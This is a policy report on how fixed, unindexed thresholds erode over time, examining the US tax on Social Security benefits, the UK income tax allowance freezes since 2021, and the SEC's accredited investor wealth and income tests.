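The lack of indexing was "not an oversight," according to *Proposals to Modify the Taxation of Social Security Benefits*, a 1993 article by Pattison and Harrington in the Social Security Administration's journal. The article traces the idea of fixed thresholds to the economist Alicia Munnell, who suggested in 1982 that thresholds might make the tax politically acceptable. She pointed out that if they stayed fixed while incomes grew, revenue would gradually approach what the government would collect under the advisory council's original plan, which was to tax half of everyone's benefits. Congress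 later rejected amendments to index the thresholds.

Robert Myers, the commission's former staff director, gave the same account at a Senate Finance Committee hearing, *Taxation of Social Security Benefits* (1993). He reminded senators that the thresholds were meant to "wither on the vine," so that in the very long run there would effectively be none. Myers had disliked the thresholds but saw a practical reason to withdraw a long-standing tax break slowly.

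Congress gave less emphasis to this at the time. The Senate Finance Committee's *Social Security Act Amendments of 1983* (1983) explains that taxing benefits would treat them more like other retirement income and strengthen the trust funds, and that the thresholds would protect people with lower incomes. But the same report estimates that revenue from the tax would rise from $2.6 billion in 1984 to $6.7 billion in 1989. The tax accounted for 16 percent of the bill's financial gains through 1989 but about 29 percent over the long range, partly because the early gains included one-off transfers into the trust funds.

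### The growing share of beneficiaries who pay

The share of beneficiaries affected had reached 39 percent by 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2013), and its 2020 edition puts the 2014 figure at 49 percent, or 25.5 million people. Both editions rely on Congressional Budget Office estimates.

| Year | Share of beneficiaries affected |
|---|---|
| 1984 | About 10% |
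| 1993 | About 18% |
| 1998 | 26% |
| 2005 | 39% |
| 2014 | 49% |
| 2050 (projected) | Over 56% of beneficiary families |

The early figures are approximate. For example, the Senate Finance Committee's announcement of its 1993 hearing gave the share at that time as 23 percent. The Social Security Administration made its projection for 2050 in 2015, before the 2017 and 2025 tax cuts, and it counted families instead of individuals.

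Even so, drift is easier to see here than in the alternative minimum tax, whose rules Congress kept changing. The first pair of thresholds has stayed the same since 1984, and the 1993 law did not extend the tax to anyone new. Inflation and growth in retirees' real incomes both pushed more people over the thresholds. The recessions of 2001 and 2008 briefly reversed the trend. The taxable share of all benefits fell from 28.6 percent in 2007 to 25.9 percent in 2009, then rose to 33 percent in 2017.

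The projection shows much slower growth after 2014, probably because many of the remaining beneficiaries have little income besides Social Security. The standard deduction, which is indexed, also protects them. The Congressional Research Service's *Taxation of Social Security Benefits and the Senior Deduction in P.L. 119-21* (2025) gives the example of a single person who receives the maximum benefit of $61,296 and has no other income. The formula makes $2,824 of the benefit taxable, but the standard deduction is larger, so the person owes no tax.

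### What the trust funds would lose

In 2024 the tax on benefits brought in $55.1 billion for Social Security, or 3.9 percent of its income, and $39.8 billion for Medicare's hospital fund, or 8.8 percent. Social Security's revenue from the tax rose to $58 billion in 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *Social Security Trust Fund Depletion Date Moved Up to 2032* (2026). Social Security paid out about $150 billion more than it took in that year, and without the tax the gap would have been almost two-fifths larger.

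Abolishing the tax would therefore cost the two programs about $950 billion over ten years if revenue stayed at its 2024 level. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Taxing Social Security Benefits Is Sound Policy*, written around 2019, puts the revenue at almost $1 trillion over a decade. Raising the thresholds would cost less, because retirees with high incomes would still pay. The tax was expected to take 12.8 percent of benefits in 2020 from households with incomes of $100,000 to $200,000, and almost nothing from those with incomes below $50,000. Income here includes untaxed benefits and the value of Medicare.

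The House of Representatives voted in the 1990s to repeal the second tier, but the final budget law kept it, according to another edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*.

Removing the thresholds while keeping the tax would raise money. In Pattison and Harrington's simulations for 1994, very few families in the bottom fifth by income would pay more, because exemptions and the standard deduction would still cover them. Most of the new payers would have middle incomes.

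### A hidden tax rise or a slow phase-in

Critics say inflation has turned a tax on the wealthy into a tax on the middle class. Johnson's *How A Tax on "Wealthy" Retirees Ended Up A Tax*, written for a seniors' campaign group, says that 10 percent were first expected to pay, but roughly half of retired households now report paying. Many payers accept the tax in principle. Retirees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Hazard for Boomers* in 2006 objected mainly to the thresholds, which would have been above $50,000 by then if Congress had adjusted them as it did the standard deduction.

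Officials have sometimes encouraged the impression that only the wealthy pay the tax. At the 1993 hearing, a Treasury official illustrated the proposed increase with families with incomes above $75,000. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the committee's chairman, asked why the official had not used $25,000, where the tax began, and called the presentation an evasion.

Supporters answer that the thresholds were a temporary concession and that exempting benefits from tax was the anomaly. Robert Ball, a former head of Social Security and member of the 1983 commission, told the same hearing that he had wanted for 30 years to tax benefits like other pensions. He thought this would also protect the program politically, because special tax treatment made benefits look like welfare instead of something people had earned.

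The comparison with private pensions partly supports the 85 percent share. Retirees generally pay tax on the part of a pension that exceeds their own after-tax contributions. Social Security's actuaries calculated that workers' contributions would cover no more than about 15 percent of their benefits, even for the groups who got the least back. But a dollar paid in decades earlier was worth more than a dollar of benefits. Pattison and Harrington report that adjusting contributions for inflation would usually reduce the taxable share to between 60 and 70 percent. Myers preferred 80 percent, falling to about 72 percent for later retirees.

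Whether the thresholds should have been indexed is a separate question from how much of a benefit should be taxable. Letitia Chambers, a budget consultant, told the senators that taxing 85 percent was reasonable if Congress indexed the thresholds. Jonathan Forman, a tax law professor, wanted to abolish the thresholds, partly because the phase-in penalizes work and saving. If the couple in the example receives an extra $1,000 of pension, another $850 of their benefits becomes taxable, so their taxable income rises by $1,850.

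The record supports the claim that Congress meant the tax to spread. But retirees may not have had fair warning, because the Senate committee's explanation of the thresholds stressed protection for people with lower incomes. Congress could have phased in the tax openly, as it did with unemployment benefits. The commission had modeled its proposed thresholds on the ones for unemployment benefits, which Congress first lowered to $12,000 for single people and $18,000 for couples, then abolished from 1987. A schedule would also have set the pace of the change in advance, whereas with fixed thresholds the pace depended on inflation.

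### The deduction for older people

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 gave people aged 65 and over a new deduction of $6,000 each for 2025 through 2028. The deduction shrinks once income exceeds $75,000, or $150,000 for couples, and those thresholds are not indexed either. It lowers many retirees' tax but does not change how much of their benefits is taxable. People aged 65 and over can claim it even if they do not receive Social Security, but the fifth of beneficiaries who are under 65 cannot.

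If both members of the example couple are over 65, the new deduction is worth $12,000 off their taxable income. Assuming they take the standard deduction and claim no credits, their 2025 tax falls from $3,495 to $2,110. Their taxable benefits remain $21,300, and they would owe nothing if those benefits weren't taxed. Indexing the benefit thresholds since 1984 would have cut the $3,495 bill by $2,315, more than the new deduction does. Their tax will rise again in 2029 if Congress lets the deduction expire.

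The trust funds lose revenue when retirees pay less tax on their benefits. Social Security's chief actuary estimated that the 2025 law would cost the program $168.6 billion over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'One Big Beautiful Bill' Quietly Costing Social Security $169 Billion*. The new deduction accounts for only part of this cost. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) explains that the law also made permanent the lower tax rates and larger standard deduction enacted in 2017.

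As with the alternative minimum tax, some of the lost revenue existed only in forecasts. Before the law passed, the trustees expected annual revenue from the tax to rise from $100 billion in 2025 to more than $140 billion by 2027, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OBBBA Would Accelerate Social Security & Medicare Insolvency*. Most of that increase depended on the 2017 tax cuts expiring.

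### The investment and Medicare taxes of 2013

Congress used fixed thresholds again in the 2010 health care legislation, which created two taxes that took effect in 2013. Both start at $200,000 for single people and $250,000 for couples. The first is a 3.8 percent tax on net investment income, such as interest, dividends and capital gains. It applies to the smaller of a household's investment income and the amount by which its total income exceeds the threshold. The second adds 0.9 percent to the Medicare tax on wages and self-employment income above the threshold. Revenue from the investment tax goes to the general budget, and revenue from the second tax goes to Medicare's hospital fund.

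A couple with $240,000 in wages and $30,000 in investment income is $20,000 over the $250,000 threshold and owes $760 under the 3.8 percent tax on investment income. It owes nothing under the 0.9 percent tax on wages because its wages are below the threshold. If both kinds of income rise by 10 percent, the couple owes the 3.8 percent tax on all $33,000 of its investment income and the 0.9 percent tax on $14,000 of its wages. Its total bill for the two taxes rises by 82 percent, to $1,380, even if prices have also risen by 10 percent and its real income is unchanged.

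These thresholds started much higher in the income distribution than those for Social Security benefits, but they are eroding in the same way. Prices rose by about 38 percent between 2013 and 2025, so the couples' threshold would now be about $345,000 if Congress had indexed it. If incomes had only kept up with prices, the share of households above the threshold would have grown about 1.9-fold, assuming a Pareto exponent of 2. Someone who earns $100,000 today will cross the $200,000 threshold in about 18 years if their pay rises by 4 percent a year.

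## Frozen income tax thresholds in the United Kingdom since 2021

British law has required income tax allowances to rise with prices since 1977, eight years before indexing took effect in the United States. Ministers can override the requirement, and they have frozen the main thresholds since April 2022. Under current plans, the freeze will last until April 2031.

Most people in the UK pay no income tax on their first £12,570 of income, called the personal allowance. They pay 20 percent on income above that, 40 percent above the higher-rate threshold of £50,270, and an additional rate of 45 percent above £125,140. Scotland sets its own rates and bands for earnings.

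### The default rule and how ministers override it

In the mid-1970s, some low-paid workers owed income tax even though they earned less than the state's minimum welfare payment. Two Labour backbenchers, Jeff Rooker and Audrey Wise, wanted to stop inflation from adding to their number. In 1977, they and Nigel Lawson, then in the Conservative opposition, amended the Labour government's Finance Bill so that tax allowances would rise each year with retail prices, as Bourne (2023) recounts in *Tories abandoned Nigel Lawson's legacy of protecting households from inflation*. A government needed Parliament's permission to skip the increase. The government followed the rule the first time it applied and expected to raise allowances by 12 percent, at a cost of about £1.2 billion a year, according to Hansard (1977), the record of parliamentary debates.

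The 1977 amendment indexed only personal allowances. In 1980 Lawson, by then a Treasury minister, extended indexing to the higher-rate bands. He also ended ministers' power to override indexing with a separate order, so they could hold allowances down only through the Finance Bill, which puts the Budget into law (Hansard, 1980).

By 2021, the default was to raise income tax thresholds each April by the rate of consumer price inflation in the previous September, according to *The effect of the personal allowance and higher rate threshold freezes* (2022) by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent budget forecaster. If ministers do nothing, the Treasury issues an order with the new amounts, which apply "unless Parliament otherwise determines," in the words of HM Treasury's *Income Tax (Indexation) Order 1991*.

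The rule requires ministers to get Parliament's approval for a freeze, but only ministers can propose one. In the 1977 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Alteration of personal reliefs*, Enoch Powell said that only a member of the government could propose a motion to raise taxes, so the choice lay with the government, "if they dare," and not with the House of Commons. In 1980 Denzil Davies, a former Labour Treasury minister, predicted that a Conservative government would never dare to deny indexing to higher-rate taxpayers, but one did in 2021.

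### The freezes in order

| Decision | Effect on income tax thresholds |
|---|---|
| March 2021 Budget | Personal allowance and higher-rate threshold frozen at £12,570 and £50,270 until April 2026 |
| November 2022 Autumn Statement | Freeze extended to April 2028, and additional-rate threshold cut from £150,000 to £125,140 from April 2023 |
| November 2025 Budget | Freeze of all three thresholds extended to April 2031 |
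| October 2026 Budget | No change |

The personal allowance was also frozen for two years from April 2019, before rising with inflation in April 2021. The additional-rate threshold had been £150,000 since 2010. The government deliberately widened the tax by cutting this threshold, which costs someone with an income of £150,000 about £1,240 a year.

Governments also changed the thresholds for National Insurance, a separate tax on earnings. In 2022 they raised the starting threshold for employees to match the personal allowance, then froze it. They also froze the starting threshold for employers, and in autumn 2024 announced a cut from £9,100 to £5,000.

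John Healey's first Budget as chancellor, on October 28, 2026, left the income tax freeze unchanged, according to Professional Adviser's *Budget 26* (2026). The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) assumes that the thresholds will rise with consumer prices again from April 2031, starting from their frozen level. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) implies that without the freeze, the personal allowance would have reached about £17,500 by then and the higher-rate threshold about £70,400.

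### Why the forecasts grew

When Parliament approved the first freeze in 2021, forecasters expected inflation to stay near 2 percent. The OBR's estimates for 2025-26 (British tax years start in April) show how much the freeze's effect depended on inflation. The most recent figures in the table come from *Follow the numbers* and *Budget freeze on personal allowance extended*, two articles by the ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

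| Estimate for 2025-26 | March 2021 | October 2021 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal allowance if indexed | £13,540 | £14,070 | £15,480 |
| Higher-rate threshold if indexed | £54,340 | £56,470 | £62,080 |
| Extra higher-rate taxpayers | 1.0 million | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| Extra revenue | £8.2 billion | £13.0 billion | £26.8 billion |

Higher inflation raised the thresholds that would have applied without the freeze. The gap between the frozen and indexed personal allowance tripled, from £970 in the first forecast to £2,910 in the last, and the gap for the higher-rate threshold grew almost as fast. Revenue grew slightly more than either gap. The first freeze raised 3.3 times what the OBR had forecast when ministers announced it, although the thresholds were exactly where ministers had said they would be.

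The forecast of how many people the freeze would bring into income tax also rose, from 1.34 million in March 2021 to 1.95 million in October.

*Fiscal implications of personal tax threshold freezes and reductions* reports that between March and November 2023 the OBR raised its revenue estimate for 2027-28 by £13.6 billion, to £42.9 billion, because it expected higher and longer-lasting inflation. These figures include National Insurance as well as income tax. In November 2025 the OBR raised its estimate for 2027-28 again because it expected higher earnings.

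The OBR's November 2025 forecast gives revenue for each year, compared with raising the thresholds in line with prices:

| Tax year | Income tax, billions of pounds | Income tax and National Insurance, billions of pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 3.0 | −4.1 |
| 2023-24 | 13.8 | 11.4 |
| 2024-25 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| 2025-26 | 28.4 | 32.7 |
| 2026-27 | 35.2 | 42.6 |
| 2027-28 | 39.8 | 49.2 |
| 2028-29 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
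| 2029-30 | 49.9 | 60.3 |
| 2030-31 | 55.5 | 66.6 |

The income tax column includes the cut in the additional-rate threshold, so its figure for 2025-26 is a little higher than the £26.8 billion above. The combined total starts below zero because raising the National Insurance threshold for employees in 2022 cost more than the income tax freeze brought in that year. Revenue then grows each year as the missed adjustments add up.

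The OBR expected the freezes to bring 5.2 million more people into income tax by 2030-31, and to move 4.8 million more to the higher rate and 600,000 more to the additional rate. It expected the share of taxpayers paying one of the two upper rates to rise from 15 percent in 2021-22 to 24 percent by then. IBTimes UK's *Income Tax Warning* (2026) repeated those shares after the October 2026 Budget.

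The OBR later estimated the number of people brought into income tax at 6.1 million, including about a million pensioners, according to GB News' *Rachel Reeves's stealth tax raid on working people*. Pensioners are affected because the state pension rises every year by at least the rate of inflation while the tax-free allowance is frozen, so the full new pension will overtake the allowance.

### One earner's tax bill

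Consider someone who earned £45,000 in 2021-22 and whose pay then rose roughly in line with prices, to £55,500 in 2025-26:

| | 2021-22 | 2025-26, frozen thresholds | 2025-26, indexed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | £45,000 | £55,500 | £55,500 |
| Personal allowance | £12,570 | £12,570 | £15,480 |
| Higher-rate threshold | £50,270 | £50,270 | £62,080 |
| Income tax | £6,486 | £9,632 | £8,004 |
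| Average rate | 14.4% | 17.4% | 14.4% |
| Marginal rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The freeze costs this person £1,628 in 2025-26, or 2.9 percent of their pay. Of that, £582 comes from the frozen personal allowance and £1,046 from the frozen higher-rate threshold. Their marginal rate has doubled, although their pay buys no more than it did four years earlier. The same thing happened to anyone who earned between about £40,700 and £50,270 in 2021-22 and whose pay kept up with prices.

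Higher marginal rates also make extra work less rewarding. The OBR estimates that by 2030-31 the freezes could reduce labor supply by the equivalent of 215,000 people working average hours.

### Thresholds frozen for longer

Some other British thresholds have gone unchanged for longer, including a 2010 rule under which a taxpayer loses £1 of personal allowance for every £2 earned above £100,000. Like the phase-out of the American AMT exemption, this raises the effective marginal rate, here from 40 to 60 percent. The higher rate applies until the allowance runs out at £125,140, which is why ministers chose that figure for the additional-rate threshold. Quilter's *Frozen income tax thresholds now seemingly a structural feature* names people close to £100,000 among those most affected by the freeze.

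The October 2026 Budget also kept the amounts that people can leave free of inheritance tax frozen until 2030, Professional Adviser reported.

Governments have also stopped indexing fuel duty, but doing so lost them revenue. The duty is supposed to rise with retail prices every year, and ministers have not raised it since 2011-12. The OBR puts the cost of the freezes and a further cut in 2022 at £139 billion between 2010-11 and 2027-28. A shortage of revenue cannot explain both policies, but visibility can, because drivers notice a higher pump price more readily than workers notice an allowance that has not risen. The same inconsistency came up in 1977, when the Treasury minister Joel Barnett found it odd that supporters of indexed tax allowances had opposed increases in petrol duty.

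### Who bears the cost

The freeze raises a lot of money from many people. According to the OBR, it accounts for almost three-fifths of the rise in taxes as a share of national output between 2022-23 and 2030-31. People who earn less than the personal allowance pay no income tax, and those on the higher rate lose the most in cash. By the same calculation as in the example, the freeze took £582 (2.9 percent of pay) from someone earning £20,000 in 2025-26, and £2,944 (4.2 percent) from someone earning £70,000.

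The freeze is less progressive than this comparison suggests, because all basic-rate taxpayers above the indexed allowance lose the same £582, which is only 1.5 percent of pay for someone earning £40,000. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Personal tax and benefits* (2025) shows a similar pattern for the extension announced in 2025. In 2030-31, the extension will cost basic-rate taxpayers £220 (1.1 percent of earnings at £20,000), higher-rate taxpayers £600 (1.0 percent at £60,000) and additional-rate taxpayers £390 (0.3 percent at £150,000), in 2025-26 prices. Additional-rate taxpayers probably lose less than higher-rate taxpayers because they have no personal allowance.

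The freeze also reverses most of an earlier tax cut. Governments almost doubled the personal allowance from £6,475 in 2010-11 to £12,500 in 2019-20, while the stated indexing policy would have raised it only to £8,600, according to the OBR's *Income tax*. Raising that £8,600 in line with later inflation gives roughly £12,000 in 2030-31, so by the end of the freeze the allowance will be worth only slightly more than if governments had indexed it since 2010. The higher-rate threshold had no comparable increase before the freeze, because the government of 2010 to 2015 lowered it before later governments raised it to £50,000.

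### The argument over visibility

Critics call the freeze a stealth tax because people pay more without any rise in the headline rates, as the consumer group Which? explains in *Income tax band freeze extended by three years*. *Thirty years of fiscal drag*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank, argues that governments can use the extra revenue to pay for tax cuts and benefits aimed at particular interest groups, while the cost is spread across the whole population, who hardly notice it.

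The latest Budget gives this complaint some support. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) states that the government "rejects broad-based tax rises." That fairly describes the new measures, since the freeze was already policy. But the OBR forecast the year before that income tax revenue from the freezes would rise by another £20 billion between 2026-27 and 2030-31, and most taxpayers will contribute to it.

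Even so, the British freeze is much easier to see than American bracket creep was in the 1970s. Ministers had to announce each freeze and put it into law, and the OBR has published how much the freezes raise and how many people they affect. The 1977 amendment was meant to create this kind of openness, which its supporters called "truth in taxation."

The amendment was less effective at giving Parliament control over the size of the tax increase, because inflation more than tripled the revenue from the freeze that Parliament approved in 2021. A rise in tax rates would also bring in more money when prices and wages go up, but the freeze adds to the effect. The OBR calculates that if earnings and prices both rose by one percentage point more than expected, income tax and National Insurance would bring in an average of £7 billion a year more, about £2.5 billion of it from the freeze.

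This objection is strongest for the 2021 decision. By November 2022 inflation was already high, and ministers extended the freeze even though they could have used any Finance Bill to restore indexing. The extensions still carry some of the same risk. In October 2026, the OBR estimated a one-in-five chance that inflation in 2027 would exceed 4.5 percent, against a central forecast of 3.5 percent.

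Barnett argued in 1977 that indexing tax allowances could not guarantee living standards. If the economy did not grow enough to pay for higher allowances, he said, the government would have to cut spending, and low-paid families could lose more in benefits than they saved in tax. A chancellor who wanted to end the freeze early would face the same trade-off, because official forecasts already include the revenue from it.

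The IEA wants Parliament to index allowances to average wages instead of prices, so that a government would need a vote to let real wage growth raise the tax burden. That would close a gap in the 1977 rule. But a wage-indexed threshold would be just as easy to freeze for several years. To limit the effect of unexpected inflation, Parliament could require ministers to renew a freeze every year, with an updated estimate of the revenue it would raise.

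## The wealth and income tests for accredited investors

A company that sells shares or other securities to the US public must normally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information about its business and finances. It can generally skip registration if it sells only to accredited investors, who are mostly institutions and people whose income or wealth is above a fixed threshold. People who cross the threshold can buy into start-ups, hedge funds and other private investments that are closed to most people, but they lose a protection, because the sellers do not have to give them the same information.

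The SEC created the category for people whose "financial sophistication and ability to sustain the risk of loss of investment" make registration unnecessary, according to its *Order Designating Certain Professional Licenses as Qualifying Natural Persons* (2020). It used income and wealth as proxies for these qualities. As with the $10,000 cash report, nobody seems to know how officials chose the amounts. The SEC wrote in 2020 that it was unclear what it had considered.

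### What the tests are worth now

Since 1982, a person has qualified with a net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse, or with an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years and a reasonable expectation of the same in the current year. In 1988 the SEC added a test for couples with a joint income above $300,000, according to Guarcini and Levin (2024), in *Review of the Accredited Investor Definition Under Dodd-Frank*. It has never raised any of these amounts. ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Pool of Accredited Investors Keeps Growing* (2023) gives the values that SEC staff calculated after adjusting for inflation:

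| Test | Amount in the rule | Adjusted for inflation to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income | $200,000 | $607,568 |
| Joint income | $300,000 | $911,352 |
| Net worth | $1,000,000 | $3,037,840 |

The adjusted figure for joint income is too high, because it applies inflation since 1982 to a test that dates from 1988. Prices rose about 2.5-fold between 1988 and 2022, so the adjusted figure should be roughly $740,000. In 2025 dollars, the two original tests equal about $670,000 of income and $3.3 million of net worth.

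The threshold's lost value matters most for investors' ability to bear a loss. Suppose two retired couples each spend 4 percent of their savings a year. The couple with $1 million outside its home has $40,000 a year on top of Social Security, and the couple with $3.3 million has $132,000. If each put half its savings into a start-up that failed, the first would have $20,000 a year left and the second $66,000.

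### The share of households that qualify

SEC staff estimated in December 2023 that 1.51 million households (1.8 percent) qualified as accredited investors in 1983 and 24.3 million (18.5 percent) in 2022, according to Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog. If the tests had been adjusted for inflation, 8.5 million households (6.5 percent) would have qualified in 2022.

The staff attributed the growth largely to inflation, but judging by their figures, other causes seem to have mattered at least as much. In 2022, 18.5 percent of households qualified, compared with the 6.5 percent that would have qualified if the thresholds had been indexed to inflation. Inflation therefore multiplied the share by 2.8. But even 6.5 percent is 3.6 times the share that qualified in 1983, because households had become richer in real terms. That increase occurred even though the net worth test no longer counted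 a family's main home.

A change in how Americans save for retirement also helped more households pass the net worth test. Many workers used to have traditional pensions, which pay an income for life and aren't usually counted in a household's net worth. Individual retirement accounts, which are counted, grew from 2.5 percent of retirement assets in the early 1980s to 34 percent in 2022, according to InvestmentNews' *Private securities investor threshold needs a rethink, warns advisor*. Someone with a retirement account can therefore qualify when someone with a traditional pension does not, even if both will have much the same income in retirement. Excluding retirement accounts would have cut the share of households that passed the net worth test in 2022 from 12.5 to 8.8 percent.

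The estimate of 18.5 percent is probably too high. The staff used the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which makes it hard to attribute all of a household's income to particular members. They therefore counted the household's total towards the $200,000 test for individuals. A couple earning $120,000 each would have passed, although neither spouse earns $200,000 and their combined income is below the $300,000 joint test.

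*How Many Accredited Investors Are There in America?* (PK, 2026) used the same survey but divided earnings between spouses. It put the share at 14.8 percent for 2022 and 17.5 percent for 2025. Changes in the method explain only about 0.2 percentage points of the increase, so the share has kept growing, even though the 2025 figure is lower than the SEC staff's estimate for 2022.

Carman, Chin and colleagues (2025), mostly SEC economists, avoided the household problem in *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* by asking individuals. Using a nationally representative survey that 6,392 people completed in January 2024, they found that 12.6 percent of people qualified, mainly through net worth. About one in eight of those who qualified had a household income below $50,000. Many of this lower-income group were retired or close to it and had substantial savings.

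### Three reviews without a change to the money tests

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled US financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, excluded a person's main home from the net worth test. The SEC wrote the change into its rules in 2011. This partly offset the effect of inflation, since a family with $700,000 in savings and a $400,000 house no longer passed the test. The change most affected people who held most of their wealth in their homes, who included many Black millionaires, according to a letter to the SEC.

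Dodd-Frank also required the SEC to review the definition every four years, and it did so in 2015, 2019 and 2023 (SEC 2023). The 2015 staff report recommended indexing the tests, according to JD Supra, but the SEC did not do so. The 2019 review was part of a wider request for public comment on the rules for private offerings, and the 2023 report made no recommendations. Cooley PubCo reported that SEC staff were then considering changes to the definition "to improve protections for investors," with a target date of April 2024. The wealth and income tests were still the same in October 2026.

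In 2020 the SEC let people qualify through any of three professional licenses for selling securities or advising investors, whatever their income or wealth. Some of that year's changes followed recommendations from the 2015 review. But the changes let more people qualify, and the SEC decided in the same rule not to change the income and wealth tests.

The SEC reasoned that investors could find information about private companies more easily than in 1982, and that it would be unfair to disqualify people who already held private investments. It also said a smaller pool of investors would make it harder for companies to raise money, especially in regions with little venture capital. The SEC was not persuaded that inflation had meaningfully weakened investor protection, because an investor with $1 million in 2020 was not necessarily less sophisticated than one with $1 million in 1982.

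That last argument covers only half of the definition, because inflation reduces the loss that $1 million can absorb even if it has no effect on what people know. The concern about removing existing investors is stronger, but it grows with every year of delay. In 2020 the SEC estimated that a full inflation adjustment would cut the share of qualifying households from 13.0 to 4.2 percent. By the staff's later figures, it would have removed almost 16 million households in 2022. The SEC could have let current investors keep their status or, as its small business advisory committee recommended in 2022, indexed the tests only to future inflation. Such indexing would have removed nobody, but it would have left all the inflation since 1982 uncorrected.

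The SEC does adjust a similar threshold for inflation. An investment adviser may charge performance fees, a share of the profits, only to "qualified clients." JD Supra's *SEC Announces 2026 Inflation Adjustment to Qualified Client Thresholds* (2026) explains that the rule requires the SEC to adjust the dollar amounts every five years. The net worth threshold rose from $2.2 million to $2.7 million on June 29, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Raises Threshold for 'Qualified Client' Status, Effective June 29, 2026* (2026).

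The SEC administers both the qualified client and accredited investor tests, and both measure personal wealth. The main difference is that the SEC is required to change the qualified client threshold, while Dodd-Frank requires it only to consider changing the accredited investor tests. A required review makes the SEC reconsider the threshold, but the people who would lose from a higher one can raise the same objections each time, and there are more of them at every review.

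### Evidence on knowledge, losses and fraud

Carman and colleagues compared accredited investors with people who had investments but did not qualify:

| | Accredited investors | Other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to 11 questions on mutual funds | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Correct answers to 3 questions on basic finance | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Correct answers to 3 questions on probability | 1.6 | 1.4 |
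| Use a professional for investment decisions | 45.3% | 19.0% |
| Report owning private securities | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Have invested after a promise of high or guaranteed returns | 16.6% | 10.1% |

Wealth and income are therefore some indication of financial knowledge, even at today's lower real thresholds. But accredited investors answered only a little more than half of the mutual fund questions correctly, and the survey does not separate people who would pass inflation-adjusted tests from those who qualify only because the thresholds were not adjusted.

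The last row of the table comes closest to measuring fraud, but it is weak evidence. The researchers asked about promised returns because people are reluctant to admit that they fell for a fraud, but some respondents may have been thinking of safe products such as bank certificates of deposit. Accredited investors are also older and richer, so they have probably received more offers with promised returns.

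When it proposed the license routes in December 2019, the SEC asked for evidence that the level of the thresholds affected fraud. State regulators and attorneys general replied with enforcement cases and warnings about private markets, but none of this showed that newly eligible investors suffered more than richer ones. The SEC treated the lack of evidence as a reason to leave the tests alone. Such evidence is hard for critics to gather, because sellers who skip registration also publish much less of the information needed to measure losses. In their 2023 review, SEC staff acknowledged that they did not know how often private investors received the information needed to judge a risk.

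The survey suggests that the harm has been limited so far. Fewer than one in twenty accredited investors reported owning private securities, so most of the people who came to qualify under the fixed thresholds have not used their new access. That could change as fund managers market private investments more widely.

### Who wants higher thresholds, and who wants none

Groups that represent investors want the SEC to restore the tests' original value. PIABA, an association of lawyers who bring claims for investors, proposed in 2020 to raise the net worth test to $2.5 million and the income tests to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for couples. This would have made up for most of the inflation since 1982. NASAA (2020), which represents state securities regulators, also wanted to exclude retirement accounts from net worth.

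Companies that raise private money prefer the wider pool of investors. The National Association of Manufacturers told the SEC that higher tests would disqualify many people who already invest in its members. The best evidence for this side is a 2019 working paper by Laura Lindsey and Luke Stein, which the SEC cited. They studied the exclusion of the main home from the wealth test and found that, where the pool of investors shrank, fewer new firms started and small new firms employed fewer people. This shows that tightening the test hurt new businesses, though not whether it left investors better off. Start-ups and other operating companies also received only 14 percent of the $19.8 trillion raised under the main set of exemptions between 2009 and 2022, and private funds received the rest.

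Other critics object to using wealth at all. Angel (2020) called the categories "caste definitions" that shut out capable investors while denying disclosure to others who may need it. Orcutt (2025), in *Amending Regulation D's Accredited-Investor Definition to Allow Natural Persons to Opt Out*, proposed letting people choose to give up the protections. A CoinDesk opinion piece (2025) argued that the rule keeps the public from investing in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the SEC should let people qualify by passing a test.

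In 2014, an SEC advisory committee suggested limiting private investments to a percentage of a person's income or assets instead. This would address the ability to bear losses more directly than any single threshold. Someone just above the current threshold could no longer risk everything, and inflation would not erode the limit.

### The exam and other routes in 2025 and 2026

Under Chairman Paul Atkins, the SEC has moved towards wider access to private funds. Until May 2025, closed-end funds that put more than 15 percent of their assets into private funds could sell only to accredited investors who invested at least $25,000. Atkins then said that staff would no longer stop these closed-end funds from selling to ordinary investors, ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported.

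On September 30, 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on letting people qualify by passing an exam, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, would develop. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*, reports that anyone 18 or over could take the exam, which would have about 75 multiple-choice questions, last two hours and cost around $100. The SEC also asked about letting certified public accountants, chartered financial analysts, certified financial planners and holders of some other licenses qualify. Its announcement proposed no change to the wealth and income tests.

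O'Bannon (2026) reports in *SEC Proposal Would Include CPAs as Accredited Investors* that the accountants' professional body supports the proposal for its members. Alois (2026) reports in *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam* that Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the trading app Robinhood, argued for the exam in *The Wall Street Journal* on November 30.

An exam would measure financial knowledge better than wealth does, but it would not show whether someone can afford a loss, since a 25-year-old with $20,000 in savings could pass. In 2020, NASAA called an earlier suggestion of a testing route "deeply flawed," and a law school clinic that helps small investors raised the concern about losses when it opposed the license routes. Limiting the share of savings that people who pass the exam may invest would address much of that concern.

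Congress has considered similar changes. The House passed the INVEST Act of 2025, which includes changes to the accredited investor definition, with bipartisan support, according to the American Action Forum. A House bill introduced in 2026 would let clients qualify through professional advice (Almazora, *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients*, July 2026). Many investment firms backed that idea in 2020, arguing that clients could rely on an adviser's expertise. The Consumer Federation of America (2020) called it "reckless and irresponsible," partly because advisers' interests can differ from their clients'.

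The next required review is due by December 2027. In 2023, SEC staff projected that about 30 percent of households would qualify by 2032 if the wealth and income thresholds stay fixed, without counting anyone who qualifies by exam.

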